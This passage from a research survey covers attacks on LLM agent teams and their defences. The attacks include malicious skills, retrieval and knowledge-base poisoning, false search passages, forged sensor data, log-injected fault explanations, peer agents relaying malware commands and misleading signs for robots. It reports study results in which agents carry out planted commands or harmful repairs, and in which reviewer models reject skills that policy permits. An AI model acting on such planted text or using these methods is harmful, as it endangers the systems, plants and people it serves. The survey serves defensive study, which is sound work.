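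Reviewers who approve skills can reject only what they recognise as harmful. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collects 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills to test how well software tells them apart. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that conventional scanners caught 21–35% of the benchmark's prompt-injection and agent-control attacks, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%.

A detector with a high detection rate can still leave reviewers with many false alarms to check. If 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious, a detector that catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 98 true alarms and 495 false ones. In *Skill-Inject*, language models acting as reviewers approved 88–99% of clean skills and caught most of the altered ones. But many also rejected skills with an added instruction that the deployer's policy explicitly allowed. Like the agents, they had trouble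 judging what was permitted.

A reviewer may also check the wrong part of a skill. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores a skill's written instructions and passes suspicious ones to a person, but it doesn't examine behaviour found only in the accompanying code. When Schmotz and colleagues moved their ambiguous instructions into a script, the attack success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. More recent models are also vulnerable to attacks through code. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded 82.2% of the time through code, 75.6% through other bundled files and 70.0% through written instructions. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were most vulnerable to written instructions.

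*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) studies a military planning system that looks up its rules in a shared collection. It lists three ways for an adversary to gain write access: a compromised source that the collection copies from, an untrusted operator, and a supply-chain attack. In this scenario the adversary can add rules but can't change existing ones. Adding rules may be enough for an attack, because the system acts on whichever rules its search returns. Locking the approved files therefore isn't sufficient if others can add new ones to the collection.

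**Retrieval.** A planted document does nothing until the team's search finds it. *Surviving the Router* (2026) tests this with a program that picks one skill for each task from 2,001 candidates, one of which is poisoned. An attack counts as successful only if the program ranks the poisoned skill first and the agent then carries out the payload:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{ranked first}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{ranked first}).$$

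A poisoned file works only if the ranking program places it high enough to be retrieved and the agent then follows its instructions. Tests that hand the file directly to the agent measure only whether the agent follows it. They therefore overstate the risk when the file has to compete with others to be retrieved, but not when it is a skill that the user has installed by name.

Schmotz and colleagues also let the adversary write one sentence of the skill's description, which goes into the system prompt. This raised the share of planted instructions that the agents carried out from 38.7% to 52.8%, averaged over three models and all three policy conditions. In some systems, the text can change after approval. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines websites that offer tools to a visiting agent and can replace, remove or redescribe them while the agent is working. Approval at the start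 of the task doesn't cover a tool that appears partway through.

### False passages that give no orders

Documents that agents consult for information can do harm even if they contain no instructions. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (April 2026), Zhan, Zhou and colleagues asked agents to judge whether claims were true, using a search tool. The researchers placed a program between the agents and the tool to replace one, three or five of every ten search results with false passages, none of which told the agent what to do.

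They measured the drift rate, which is the share of wrong verdicts among the cases where the agent gave a verdict at all:

$$DR = P(r \ne y \mid r \ne \bot),$$

where $r$ is the agent's verdict, $y$ the correct one and $\bot$ means that the agent declined to answer. Across five models, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong with clean search results. The rate rose to 40.2% with one false passage in ten, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Nine unaltered passages gave surprisingly little protection against a false one, perhaps because the adversary writes a passage that addresses the claim directly and the genuine results may only touch on it.

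The drift rate also varied with writing style. It was 54.8% for passages in the neutral tone of a news agency, 42.4% for formal, citation-heavy text and 36.9% for rumours. A filter that looks for pushy or suspicious language would probably miss the neutral passages, which were the most effective.

The researchers repeated the test with five newer models, using five false passages in ten. The average drift rate was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 26.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, at 52.4%. These models have successors by now, but the improvement over one generation was modest.

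Zhan and colleagues also report that agents wrongly rejected true claims more often when the wording was cautious (14.5%) than when it was confident (6.8%). Their percentages for individual models imply only about ten errors with cautious wording and five with confident wording, so this needs a larger test.

Another experiment used false structure instead of false claims, adding invented papers whose references led in circles to a database of real ones. The newer models followed these references in 72.7% of runs on average. Among the older models, Llama-3-70B seemed almost immune at 5.6%, but it had used the database properly in only eight of 450 runs, and seven of those eight got caught in the loop. As with Progent, the low attack rate mostly reflected the agent's failure to do the work.

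The defences had a similar drawback. Telling agents to scrutinise tool output cut the success rate of false passages from 41% to 14%, but also lowered the share of clean tasks the agents completed from 83% to 54%. A filter that removes statistically unusual text cut attack success to 22% and clean-task completion to 48%.

Whether an agent believes a false passage may depend on what else it can check. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied agents that look for weaknesses in software with the help of published write-ups. They planted write-ups containing a false technical claim and recorded whether the agent's strategy came to depend on it. Each took 30–60 minutes to write. The researchers divide the claims into three levels:

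- The agent can check the claim against code or settings it has in front of it.
- It can't check the claim directly, but may know enough from training to doubt it.
- The answer depends on how some outside component behaves when it runs, which the agent can neither see nor recall.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged false claims about 11 real software vulnerabilities. It rejected the claims about the three well-documented ones and another claim that an earlier model had accepted. It accepted all seven claims about recent vulnerabilities that the researchers place in the last level. Better training can therefore help a model judge claims it might know something about, but it can't supply unpublished facts.

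The pattern is plausible but partly circular, because Park and colleagues assigned the levels for these vulnerabilities partly by looking at which claims the agent accepted. They also present one practice challenge both as a case the agent could check against code and as one that depended on runtime behaviour. In some tests they removed the correct write-ups, so the results describe an adversary whose claims had little correct information to compete with.

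Asking the agent to separate what it had verified from what it had only read cut acceptance from 100% to about zero in five challenges. In those challenges, the agents could still consult the source code. A plant's agent team that retrieves a false statement about the inside of a sealed pump might correctly mark it as unverified and still not know what to do. Retrieving several sources helps if at least one is right, but an adversary can publish several false ones that agree.

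### A genuine procedure in the wrong plant state

An adversary can also misuse a document without changing it. Suppose the plant's manual contains a correct procedure for taking a cooling pump out of service. Its entry conditions, which must hold before anyone starts, are normal operation, a second pump running and a steady coolant level. During a coolant leak, a message asks the team to carry out this procedure and cites its correct number. The sender could be an adversary, or a supervisor who hasn't noticed the leak.

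The team retrieves the procedure from its approved store and runs five checks.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Did the engineering office sign this exact text? | Pass |
| Revision | Is this the current version? | Pass |
| Content scan | Does the text contain a planted instruction? | Pass |
| Citation | Is the proposed action a step in the cited procedure? | Pass |
| Entry conditions | Is the plant in the state that the procedure requires? | Fail |

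More careful work on the signature wouldn't help. Let $V(d, \sigma, k)$ be 1 if signature $\sigma$ on document $d$ is valid under the engineering office's key $k$, and let $E(d, x)$ be 1 if plant state $x$ meets the document's entry conditions. The team should start the procedure only if

$$V(d, \sigma, k) \times E(d, x) = 1.$$

The signature check $V$ doesn't depend on the plant state $x$, so it gives the same result whether or not there is a leak. Here $V = 1$ and $E = 0$, and the team should refuse.

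An adversary can carry out this attack without write access to the manual by influencing which procedure the team picks. An email describing the wrong problem might be enough. Computer operations have the same weakness. A runbook for switching to a backup database may be safe when the backup is up to date but destroy recent records when it isn't.

The rules in NRT-Bench don't replace checking a procedure's entry conditions. A genuine procedure that doesn't fit the situation could still satisfy the guardrail that requires a citation. The stricter approval that Lee and colleagues require in an emergency helps only if the approver notices that the procedure doesn't apply.

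To automate the check, a deployer has to turn the entry conditions into tests that software can run. "Coolant level steady" might become a limit on how far the level may move in ten minutes. The software should read the values from the instruments, not from the message or an agent's summary, because an adversary could write that the plant is operating normally. It should repeat the check before each important step, since a leak may begin after the team has started. If a procedure's entry conditions are missing or vague, the team should ask an engineer.

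Bilal and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for agents that manage networks. They describe each level of autonomy by three things,

$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}}, \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}}, \mathcal{G}_k),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}}$ are the tools that only look things up, $\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}}$ are those that can change something, and $\mathcal{G}_k$ are checks that the agent can't bypass. In their example, an agent responding to a slow web service may propose reversing a recent update. Other software then checks the proposal against policy and against properties that the system must keep, and tries it on a small part of the service first, ready to undo it. They find much better evidence for agents that read and diagnose than for agents that make changes themselves. A plant usually can't try stopping a pump on a small part of the reactor, so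 more depends on the check beforehand, and an adversary who can falsify the instrument readings could make the entry conditions appear to hold.

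## Sensor feeds, logs and telemetry

Telemetry consists of the measurements, logs and other records that a system sends to whoever monitors it. Agents read it to find out what is happening. For example, a plant team that checks a procedure's entry conditions against its instruments needs those instruments to be right. A deployer would normally have agents treat telemetry as strong evidence but not follow instructions that appear in it. An adversary can attack telemetry in two ways.

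One attack is to falsify a measurement. If a gauge reads 14.5 megapascals (MPa) when the true pressure is 15.5, a team that follows the plant's rules perfectly might start emergency cooling that the plant doesn't need. A false normal reading could be worse, because the team would miss a real leak.

An attacker can also put words where the system will record them, such as in an error message or on a sign in front of a robot's camera. A language model may then treat the words as an instruction. In their survey of robots and other embodied agents, Liu and colleagues call the two properties under attack fact integrity and instruction integrity.

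*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking that every tool output has the expected fields, data types and lengths. Like any strict format, these checks protect only instruction integrity.

### False readings that agree with each other

Gauges fail without an adversary, so control centres compare readings to find bad ones. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that the usual comparison misses a class of coordinated errors.

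Suppose a control centre has $m$ readings $z$ and wants to estimate $n$ unknown quantities $x$, which together make up the state of the system. The standard linear model is

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state and $e$ is random measurement error. The weighted least-squares estimate is

$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. The control centre then calculates the residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, which is the difference between the actual readings and the ones the estimate predicts. If its length exceeds a threshold $\tau$, some of the readings are probably bad.

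Now suppose an adversary adds the error $a = Hc$ to the readings, for any $c$ they like. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate moves by $c$ and the residual doesn't change. The false readings match what uncompromised meters would have produced if the state had really shifted by $c$, so a test based on the residual can't detect them.

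For example, suppose three equally accurate gauges measure the same pressure. Then $H$ is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average reading. All three gauges read 15.5 MPa, and a low-pressure alarm sounds if the average falls below 15.1 MPa.

| Gauges lowered by 1 MPa | Readings | Average | Length of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5, 15.5, 15.5 | 15.5 | 0 | No |
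| One | 14.5, 15.5, 15.5 | 15.17 | 0.82 | No |
| Two | 14.5, 14.5, 15.5 | 14.83 | 0.82 | Yes |
| All three | 14.5, 14.5, 14.5 | 14.5 | 0 | Yes |

Lowering one gauge's reading leaves a visible residual and triggers no alarm, while lowering all three triggers a false alarm and leaves no residual. When two gauges are altered, the residual reveals a problem, but it is largest for the unaltered gauge. A common repair is to discard the reading with the largest residual and recalculate, which in this case leaves only the two false readings, in perfect agreement.

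Real gauges never agree exactly, so the threshold has to allow some disagreement, and an adversary can exploit that allowance. If the check accepts residuals up to length 1, lowering a single gauge by 1.21 MPa brings the average just below 15.1 with a residual of 0.99. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) uses similar reasoning to design an attack on an agent that tracks electricity demand. The false readings are off by 600 MW, about 1.5 times the agent's usual forecast error, which is large enough not to disappear in the noise but small enough not to trip a simple threshold.

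In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that altering ten was usually enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. Ten can be enough because each meter depends on only a few parts of the state, so most entries of $Hc$ can be zero. They also proved that an adversary who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always find an undetectable attack. In the gauge example $m - n = 2$, so this guarantee requires control of all three gauges.

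The adversary has to know $H$, which changes whenever the grid's layout does, and many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also only an approximation, and experienced operators might notice something odd. According to *GridAnchor* (2026), the attack prompted many newer detectors. But these look for corrupted measurements and would not catch an agent that receives correct measurements and reports something false about them.

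Stuxnet used a simpler method. This malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them to the monitoring systems while it interfered with the centrifuges. Recorded readings already agree with each other, so an attacker can replay them without knowing $H$. If a real leak lowered the pressure in the gauge example, replaying 15.5 on all three gauges would hide it.

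A team can test for a simple replay by making a small, safe change to the plant and watching whether the readings respond. Signed timestamps would also expose old readings, unless the adversary controls the device that signs them. An adversary can also hide a fault by blocking the readings. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) therefore proposes that telemetry include a record of what it covers, so that an agent can distinguish a healthy system with nothing to report from a lost connection.

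### Redundant sensors with a shared write path

Engineers may install three gauges because all three are unlikely to fail together by accident, but an attacker may still be able to compromise them together. If all three send their readings through one data collector, anyone who controls the collector can change all the readings at once. The gauges may also share a maintenance contractor, a software update or a database. If one agent reads all three and tells its colleagues that the pressure is low, those colleagues are relying on a single channel, the agent's message.

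Let $p$ be the probability that an adversary compromises any one gauge directly, and $q$ the probability that they compromise the shared path. If these events are independent, the probability that they control all three is

$$q + (1-q)p^3.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and no shared path, that chance is one in a million. With a shared path and $q = 1\%$, it is about one in a hundred, and adding gauges hardly lowers it. One in a million is too low for identical gauges, because a method that works on one will probably work on the others.

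Protecting a few well-chosen meters can help more than adding unprotected ones. Let $H_S$ be the rows of $H$ for the meters that the adversary can't alter. An undetectable attack has to leave those readings unchanged, so it needs a nonzero $c$ with

$$H_S c = 0.$$

If $H_S$ has rank $n$, no such $c$ exists, so the defender needs at least $n$ protected meters. One is enough in the gauge example, because the adversary can't move the average without making the other gauges differ from the protected one. But the team also has to know which gauge to trust, or it may accept the two false readings because they are the majority. A deployer should decide in advance which gauge that is.

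### Outsiders' text in the logs of operations agents

Operations agents read a computer system's telemetry, work out why a service is failing, and propose or carry out a repair. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders with no special access can write into that telemetry. When a request to a website fails, the website often logs part of what the visitor sent, such as a username that doesn't exist. In one test application, 120 requests left planted text in 29 telemetry entries. The errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent, so the outsider can influence when the agent runs.

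The planted text gave a false explanation for the errors and a matching repair that would make the system less secure. The repair was to install software from the adversary's source, return to an older version with known security holes, or weaken the configuration. The researchers tested every combination of the three repairs, three applications, two agent designs and two models five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack succeeded if the agent's proposed solution matched the adversary's.

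Overall, 90% of the trials succeeded. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. It was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel-booking application where the adversary could write only into records of web addresses, which garbled the planted text. (The breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, two more than a 90% success rate implies.)

Ordinary commands planted in the telemetry failed in every run, even in the setup that had been easiest to attack. The agents identified the telemetry as malicious in 53.6% of these runs and usually ignored it in the rest. Both kinds of attack used the same route and aimed at the same harmful repairs. The agents would not obey a command in a log, but they believed a log's explanation of the fault and made the repair that seemed to follow from it.

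The agents also made the false explanations more convincing. In one case, an agent correctly added the exact version of the web server, which the adversary had not supplied. A person asked to approve the repair would see a diagnosis with accurate details about their own system.

The applications had no real faults, so there was no correct explanation to set against the adversary's. A real fault might have made the attack harder. Both models were also old by 2026, and comparing only two models gives weak evidence for the researchers' view that more capable models are safer.

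*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested commands planted in logs and made to look like recommended repairs. Eight models each faced 32 attacks five times, and the test software intercepted dangerous commands before they ran. Each model also completed 50 trials with clean logs.

| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried a dangerous command with clean logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
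| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

In 19.4% of trials, Claude Sonnet tried a dangerous command other than the planted one, which it never did with clean logs. Counting only exact copies of the planted command would miss this and make the model look immune. Claude Opus tried dangerous commands about as often with clean logs as with planted text, so the attacks don't seem to have made it more dangerous overall. Some of the clean logs described repairs that were already finished, and a model that repeats old commands can do damage without any adversary. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns without validating the patterns, so the second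 and third columns are less certain than the first.

These results are consistent with the other study, in which ordinary planted commands failed. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials, but in all five it followed a command that cited an invented procedure number. Planted text seems to work better when it resembles what an agent expects to find in a log.

The log formatting also hid the attacks from the filters. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same text without the formatting. Telling the agents to report their findings without making repairs worked much better. Every model except Llama then tried the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, while Llama still tried it in 30.0%.

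### Fields from the provider and fields from the client

A log entry often contains data from more than one source. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) distinguishes fields that a cloud provider determines itself from fields supplied by the client, meaning whoever sends a request. Some fields are harder to classify.

| Field | Where it comes from | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
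| Time of the request | Provider's clock | Choose when to send the request |
| Sender's network address | Provider's record of the connection | Use any machine they control |
| File name, username or browser description | Client | Write almost any text |
| Number of failed requests | Provider's count | Raise it by causing more failures |

The provider should record the client's text accurately, because investigators may need it. But the agent team can treat that text differently from the provider's own fields only if the team's software keeps the two separate, as with a web page and its readers' comments.

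Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that investigates activity around a decoy, a fake storage area that no honest user has a reason to visit. The decoy produces few false alarms, but the people who write to it are mostly intruders, who can choose file names for the agent to read. The researchers recommend limiting the length of client text, neutralising special characters, marking the text as data and keeping the raw text away from the software that links related events. Their prototype groups events using only the provider's fields but doesn't implement the other protections.

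Pasquini and colleagues propose removing the client's text altogether. During setup of their defence, AIOpsShield, the defender sends failing requests that contain a harmless marker, then searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model drafts templates for recognising these fields, and the researchers suggest that a person check the templates. When the agent reads the telemetry, software replaces each piece of outside text with a label such as "User#12". Repeated text gets the same label, so the agent can see, for example, that one user caused forty errors, but not what the user wrote.

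None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them against this defence. They did not test an adversary who adapted to it, for example by looking for a field that the setup stage had missed. The defence may also fail on logs without a regular structure, and it doesn't cover other channels. The researchers report no practical loss of performance, though an agent would presumably struggle with a fault caused by the exact text that the defence hides. The defence also doesn't change the error count, which is accurate but which an outsider can still raise by causing real errors.

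Software has to attach origin labels outside the text, because an attacker can forge anything inside it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the request that produced it fixed this weakness.

### A proxy for security logs

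Security teams can't always remove outside text, since an attacker's own words may be evidence of the attack. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how to screen the text instead, using a proxy program that sits between the logs and an analyst model. The proxy first uses a model to check incoming text for injections. If this check finds none, the proxy passes the text on for analysis, then checks the reply for private data.

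The researchers tested the proxy on 200 adversarial texts and 1,000 ordinary log lines. It raised the share of adversarial texts that the same model identified (called recall) from 25.0% to 94.5%. It also wrongly blocked one ordinary line, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With one error in 1,000 lines, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or 50 false blocks per 10,000 lines.

The recall figure probably doesn't apply to the most effective log attacks. The adversarial texts were harmful requests taken from general collections, put into log format and sometimes disguised with encoding or lookalike letters. Such requests are easier to spot in a log than a plausible but false explanation of a fault. Pasquini and colleagues' false explanations consistently got past three existing injection detectors.

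The proxy also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, partly because ordinary text needs three model calls in a row. Putting a smaller model in front to pick out suspicious texts cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%. Koutidis and colleagues recommend the system for work where a person approves each action or a delay is acceptable.

A second layer limits the analyst model to a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or stopping a process. Other software checks the details and builds the command, so the model can't write commands itself. In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases it correctly proposed blocking an address. In four others it proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling a user account. In the remaining case it named an invalid target for stopping a process, which the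 software's format check would have rejected.

The researchers count those four as contained because blocking an address is on the list of permitted actions. But if false log entries convinced the model that an important customer was an attacker, it could block the customer, whose address would pass the format check like any other.

### Cameras, signs and sound

Robots face both kinds of attack through their sensors. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of systems that use vision-language models, which process images and text together. They chose the wording by automated search. They tested the signs on drone emergency landings, driving, aerial object tracking and a real robotic vehicle, and the signs consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

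In such an attack, the camera works correctly and the model may read the sign perfectly, but it wrongly lets the sign direct its task. Liu and colleagues point out that filtering for malicious text won't solve this, because a harmless-looking sentence can still redirect a robot. They argue that the robot needs limits on what the text around it is allowed to change. It can't ignore signs altogether, though, because some have legitimate authority, as a maintenance manual does. A driverless car, for example, has to obey a stop sign.

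A numerical sensor can also affect the text of a prompt. *RIPA* (2026) tests this on robots with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and runs each attack 100 times on each of five models. Software takes 360 distance readings, finds the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions and adds a written description of the result to the system prompt. An adversary who sends false scans can therefore change the highest-ranked part of the prompt without writing any of its words. Moving the description to a lower-ranked part would reduce its authority, but the robot might still swerve to avoid an obstacle that didn't exist.

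Sound is harder to classify, because a microphone may pick up both orders and evidence. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) warns that an adversary could fake a spoken command to override a human operator. If software converts speech to text before the model receives it, the model can't use the sound of the voice to identify the speaker. Separate software would have to do that, and an adversary might fool it with a recording or an imitation.

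A small error can grow in a moving robot because a distorted image changes the robot's next movement, which changes what its camera records next. Tests on single images don't capture this feedback. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 58 attack studies involved raw sensor signals, while only four directly involved the structured picture of the world that a planner uses. They also found much less testing in physical settings than on digital images. Outside digital tests, a printed pattern has to keep working as the angle, distance and lighting change.

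*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes an attack on the link between a robot and a model running on a remote server. The adversary can change both the sensor data sent to the model and the commands the model sends back. Extra cameras and microphones don't help if all their data travels over a link the adversary controls.

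## Other agents and shared memory

An agent in a team usually relies on other agents to read emails, search manuals and watch instruments, and on shared notes about earlier work. Few outsiders can write directly to either channel, and agents tend to believe what they read there. But much of what the other agents report and the notes contain originally came from outside the team.

### How a claim gains trust on the way

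Suppose a stranger emails the plant to say that the main cooling pump has a cracked bearing. The agent that handles email writes in its morning summary that the bearing is reportedly cracked. A maintenance agent reads the summary and adds the pump to its list of known faults. When a planning agent reads the list, it sees no sign that the claim came from a stranger, and the claim looks like a finding by the agent whose job is to know about faults.

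Nobody lied after the first step, but a summary can easily leave out the source of a claim. Rewriting also removes details that might have made a reader suspicious, such as an unfamiliar address or pushy wording.

One claim can also look like several. If three colleagues repeat the story about the bearing, the planning agent may count three independent reports. Suppose it starts by giving the story a 1% chance of being true, and treats each report as four times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to about 4%, and three independent reports would raise it to 39%. Since all three go back to the same email, 4% is the right answer, but the team can only find this out if it records where each report began.

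### Three ways a colleague can mislead

| What happened | Does the message pass a check on its sender? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary has compromised the agent, through its software or a successful injection | Yes | Limits on what the agent can do or order, and a separate check of its claims |
| An adversary is impersonating the agent | Not without the agent's key or password | The check on the sender |
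| An honest agent repeats a false claim | Yes | A record of where the claim came from, and a separate check of the claim |

In NRT-Bench, a compromised agent was about as dangerous as a forged message from a manager. An uncompromised agent with bad information is hard to investigate because it is working as intended. Replacing it won't help, since the new agent will read the same email containing that information.

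### The lowest-label rule

Biba's principle that information can't rise to a higher integrity level gives agent teams a simple rule: an output takes the lowest integrity label among its inputs. If an agent with label $\ell(a)$ reads items $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and writes $y$, then

$$\ell(y) = \min\big(\ell(a), \ell(x_1), \dots, \ell(x_n)\big).$$

The formula must include the agent's own label because a compromised agent can write a false report from true inputs. Everything in the agent's prompt counts as an input, even text that seems irrelevant, because software can't determine which parts of the prompt influenced a given sentence.

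Suppose that at the plant, signed procedures, protected instruments and the deployer's instructions have label 3, records that staff enter have label 2, known suppliers have label 1, and everyone else has label 0. All four agents have label 3. The plant's software accepts a request to stop the pump only if the request's label is at least 2.

| Step | Agent | Inputs, with labels | Output | Label of output |
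|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail | Deployer's instructions (3), stranger's email (0) | Summary that mentions a cracked bearing | 0 |
| 2 | Maintenance | Summary (0), staff inspection records (2) | List of faults that includes the pump | 0 |
| 3 | Planning | List of faults (0), manual (3), temperature readings (3) | Proposal to stop the pump | 0 |
| 4 | Control | Proposal (0), manual (3) | Request to stop the pump | 0 |

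The software blocks the request without having to detect an attack. By step 4, the text might be a well-argued proposal that cites the manual correctly, which a filter for suspicious wording would probably let through.

This works only if software keeps the labels and enforces them. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested a label that was only text. An agent's memory contained a false rule about copying outgoing emails to an outside address. When the agent recalled the rule, the software prefixed it with a note marking it as unvalidated. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 each sent an email to the outside address in all 50 runs, just as they did without the note.

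### What the rule costs, and endorsement

Under this rule, nearly everything ends up at the lowest label, 0. If 5% of the items that agents read come from strangers, and an agent reads 50 random items before it writes something, only about 8% of its outputs will avoid label 0 ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$). Other agents then read those outputs, which lowers their labels too. Shared memory makes this worse, since one entry with a low label lowers the label of every agent that retrieves it, including agents that start work weeks later.

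A deployer can slow this down by giving each email to a fresh copy of the mail agent, so that one stranger's message doesn't affect the label of the next summary. That doesn't help when the team needs the stranger's information, because somebody has to be able to act on it if the bearing really is cracked.

Endorsement can solve this problem. For example, a mechanic could inspect the bearing and enter the result in the maintenance records with label 2. Treating the result as a new claim with a new source is safer than raising the email's label, because the email may contain other claims that the mechanic never checked. The planning agent should then start again from the inspection record, without the email or the old list of faults in its prompt. Otherwise its proposal would still have label 0.

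Another agent can do the mechanic's job only if it has evidence besides the email, such as a vibration reading, and a fixed rule about what that evidence proves. If it just reads the email and agrees, the email is an input to its opinion, so the opinion also gets label 0.

The person or system that grants endorsements becomes a target. If a reviewer approves 2% of false claims and the mistakes are independent, an adversary who submits 50 false claims has about a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The reviewer may also rely on a summary written by the agents whose output they are reviewing.

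### Agents that accept from peers what they refuse from users

In the best-known experiment on trust between agents, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, 2025) tried to make agents install malware through three routes: a direct request from a user, hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, and a request from another agent. In the third setup, an agent without command-line access read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that had such access. Each of 18 models faced six versions of the attack, with up to three runs per version.

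| Route | Models that installed the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These figures are the share of models that gave way at least once in up to 18 tries, so a model that gave way once counts the same as one that gave way every time. The researchers also give a success rate for the most effective version of the attack on each route, which was 77.8% for the document and 100% for the other agent. The attack therefore seems to have worked more reliably through the other agent.

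Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and will do for them what they refuse to do for users. However, only three models had refused anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B resisted the attack when it came from the document but not when it came from the user. Llama 4 resisted both, so the claim about refusing users is based on one model.

The second agent also didn't see the same text. The versions sent by a user or hidden in a document included pushy language meant to override the model's caution, which the first agent removed before passing on the command. A model might have refused the original because of its wording and accepted the bare command because it looked ordinary, whoever sent it. The second agent may also have complied because its whole job was to run what the first agent sent. Sending identical text from a user and from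 a peer, to an agent with the same job, would separate these explanations. The danger for a deployer is much the same either way, because relaying tends to remove suspicious wording.

In a further test, three of the models had only one tool, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Attacks through the user and document routes still worked by smuggling a command into the tool's input. Attacks through the peer route failed because the second agent took only the network address from the message and dropped the rest. When the researchers used a file-search tool that can also run commands, all three models were vulnerable again. An agent that relays a message can remove an attack as well as disguise it, and here the outcome depended on how much the tool allowed.

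All 18 models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. In the document and peer tests, users of compromised systems still got correct answers to their questions and would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Scoring what peers say

If a message from a colleague may be false, the team could try to judge the message itself. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores messages for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. The researchers measure a model's attention (how strongly its internal components draw on each part of a text) while it reads the message, rather than asking for its opinion. Six small classifiers then use these measurements to estimate the probability that the message fails each standard. The researchers trained them on over 20,000 examples, in which each bad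 message breaks exactly one standard.

The tests used teams that answered questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote code, with the agents arranged in a chain, a tree or a fully connected group. Across four kinds of attack, the method flagged 77–90% of malicious messages and 7–10% of clean ones. GPT-4o, when asked to score the messages, caught only 50–68% of the malicious ones.

A false-alarm rate of 7–10% is high for a team that exchanges many messages. At 8%, a job with ten honest messages has about a 57% chance of losing at least one, if the errors are independent. He et al. write that accuracy without an attack fell by less than 2%, but in their results the error rate rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

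They also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent with more than 80% of its recent messages flagged. This removed every agent they counted as malicious and no agent in the runs without an attack. In one of the four attacks, however, the adversary intercepted messages and altered them, so the removed agent was presumably honest. The team would have lost a good member while the adversary kept access to its communications. A check for tampering would have shown that the messages were altered after the agent sent them.

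This method would have difficulty catching the bearing story, which is clear, relevant, consistent and well written. Only the score for factual accuracy could expose it. When that score is uncertain, the system queries a model with access to Google Search, but a search can't show whether a particular pump has a cracked bearing. An agent that lies once in a hundred messages would also never reach the threshold for removal. Scores for content could catch crude sabotage that labels miss, such as nonsense from an agent with a high label, but they can't replace a record of origin.

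### Robot teams

Robots that share maps, tasks and observations have the same problem, with physical consequences. If one robot reports that a corridor is clear, another may drive down it. In a survey covering work up to August 2026, Liu and colleagues name four studies of attacks between robots. One examines how prompt injection spreads through a robot team, and another, InfectBot, examines how unsafe actions spread from a single compromised robot.

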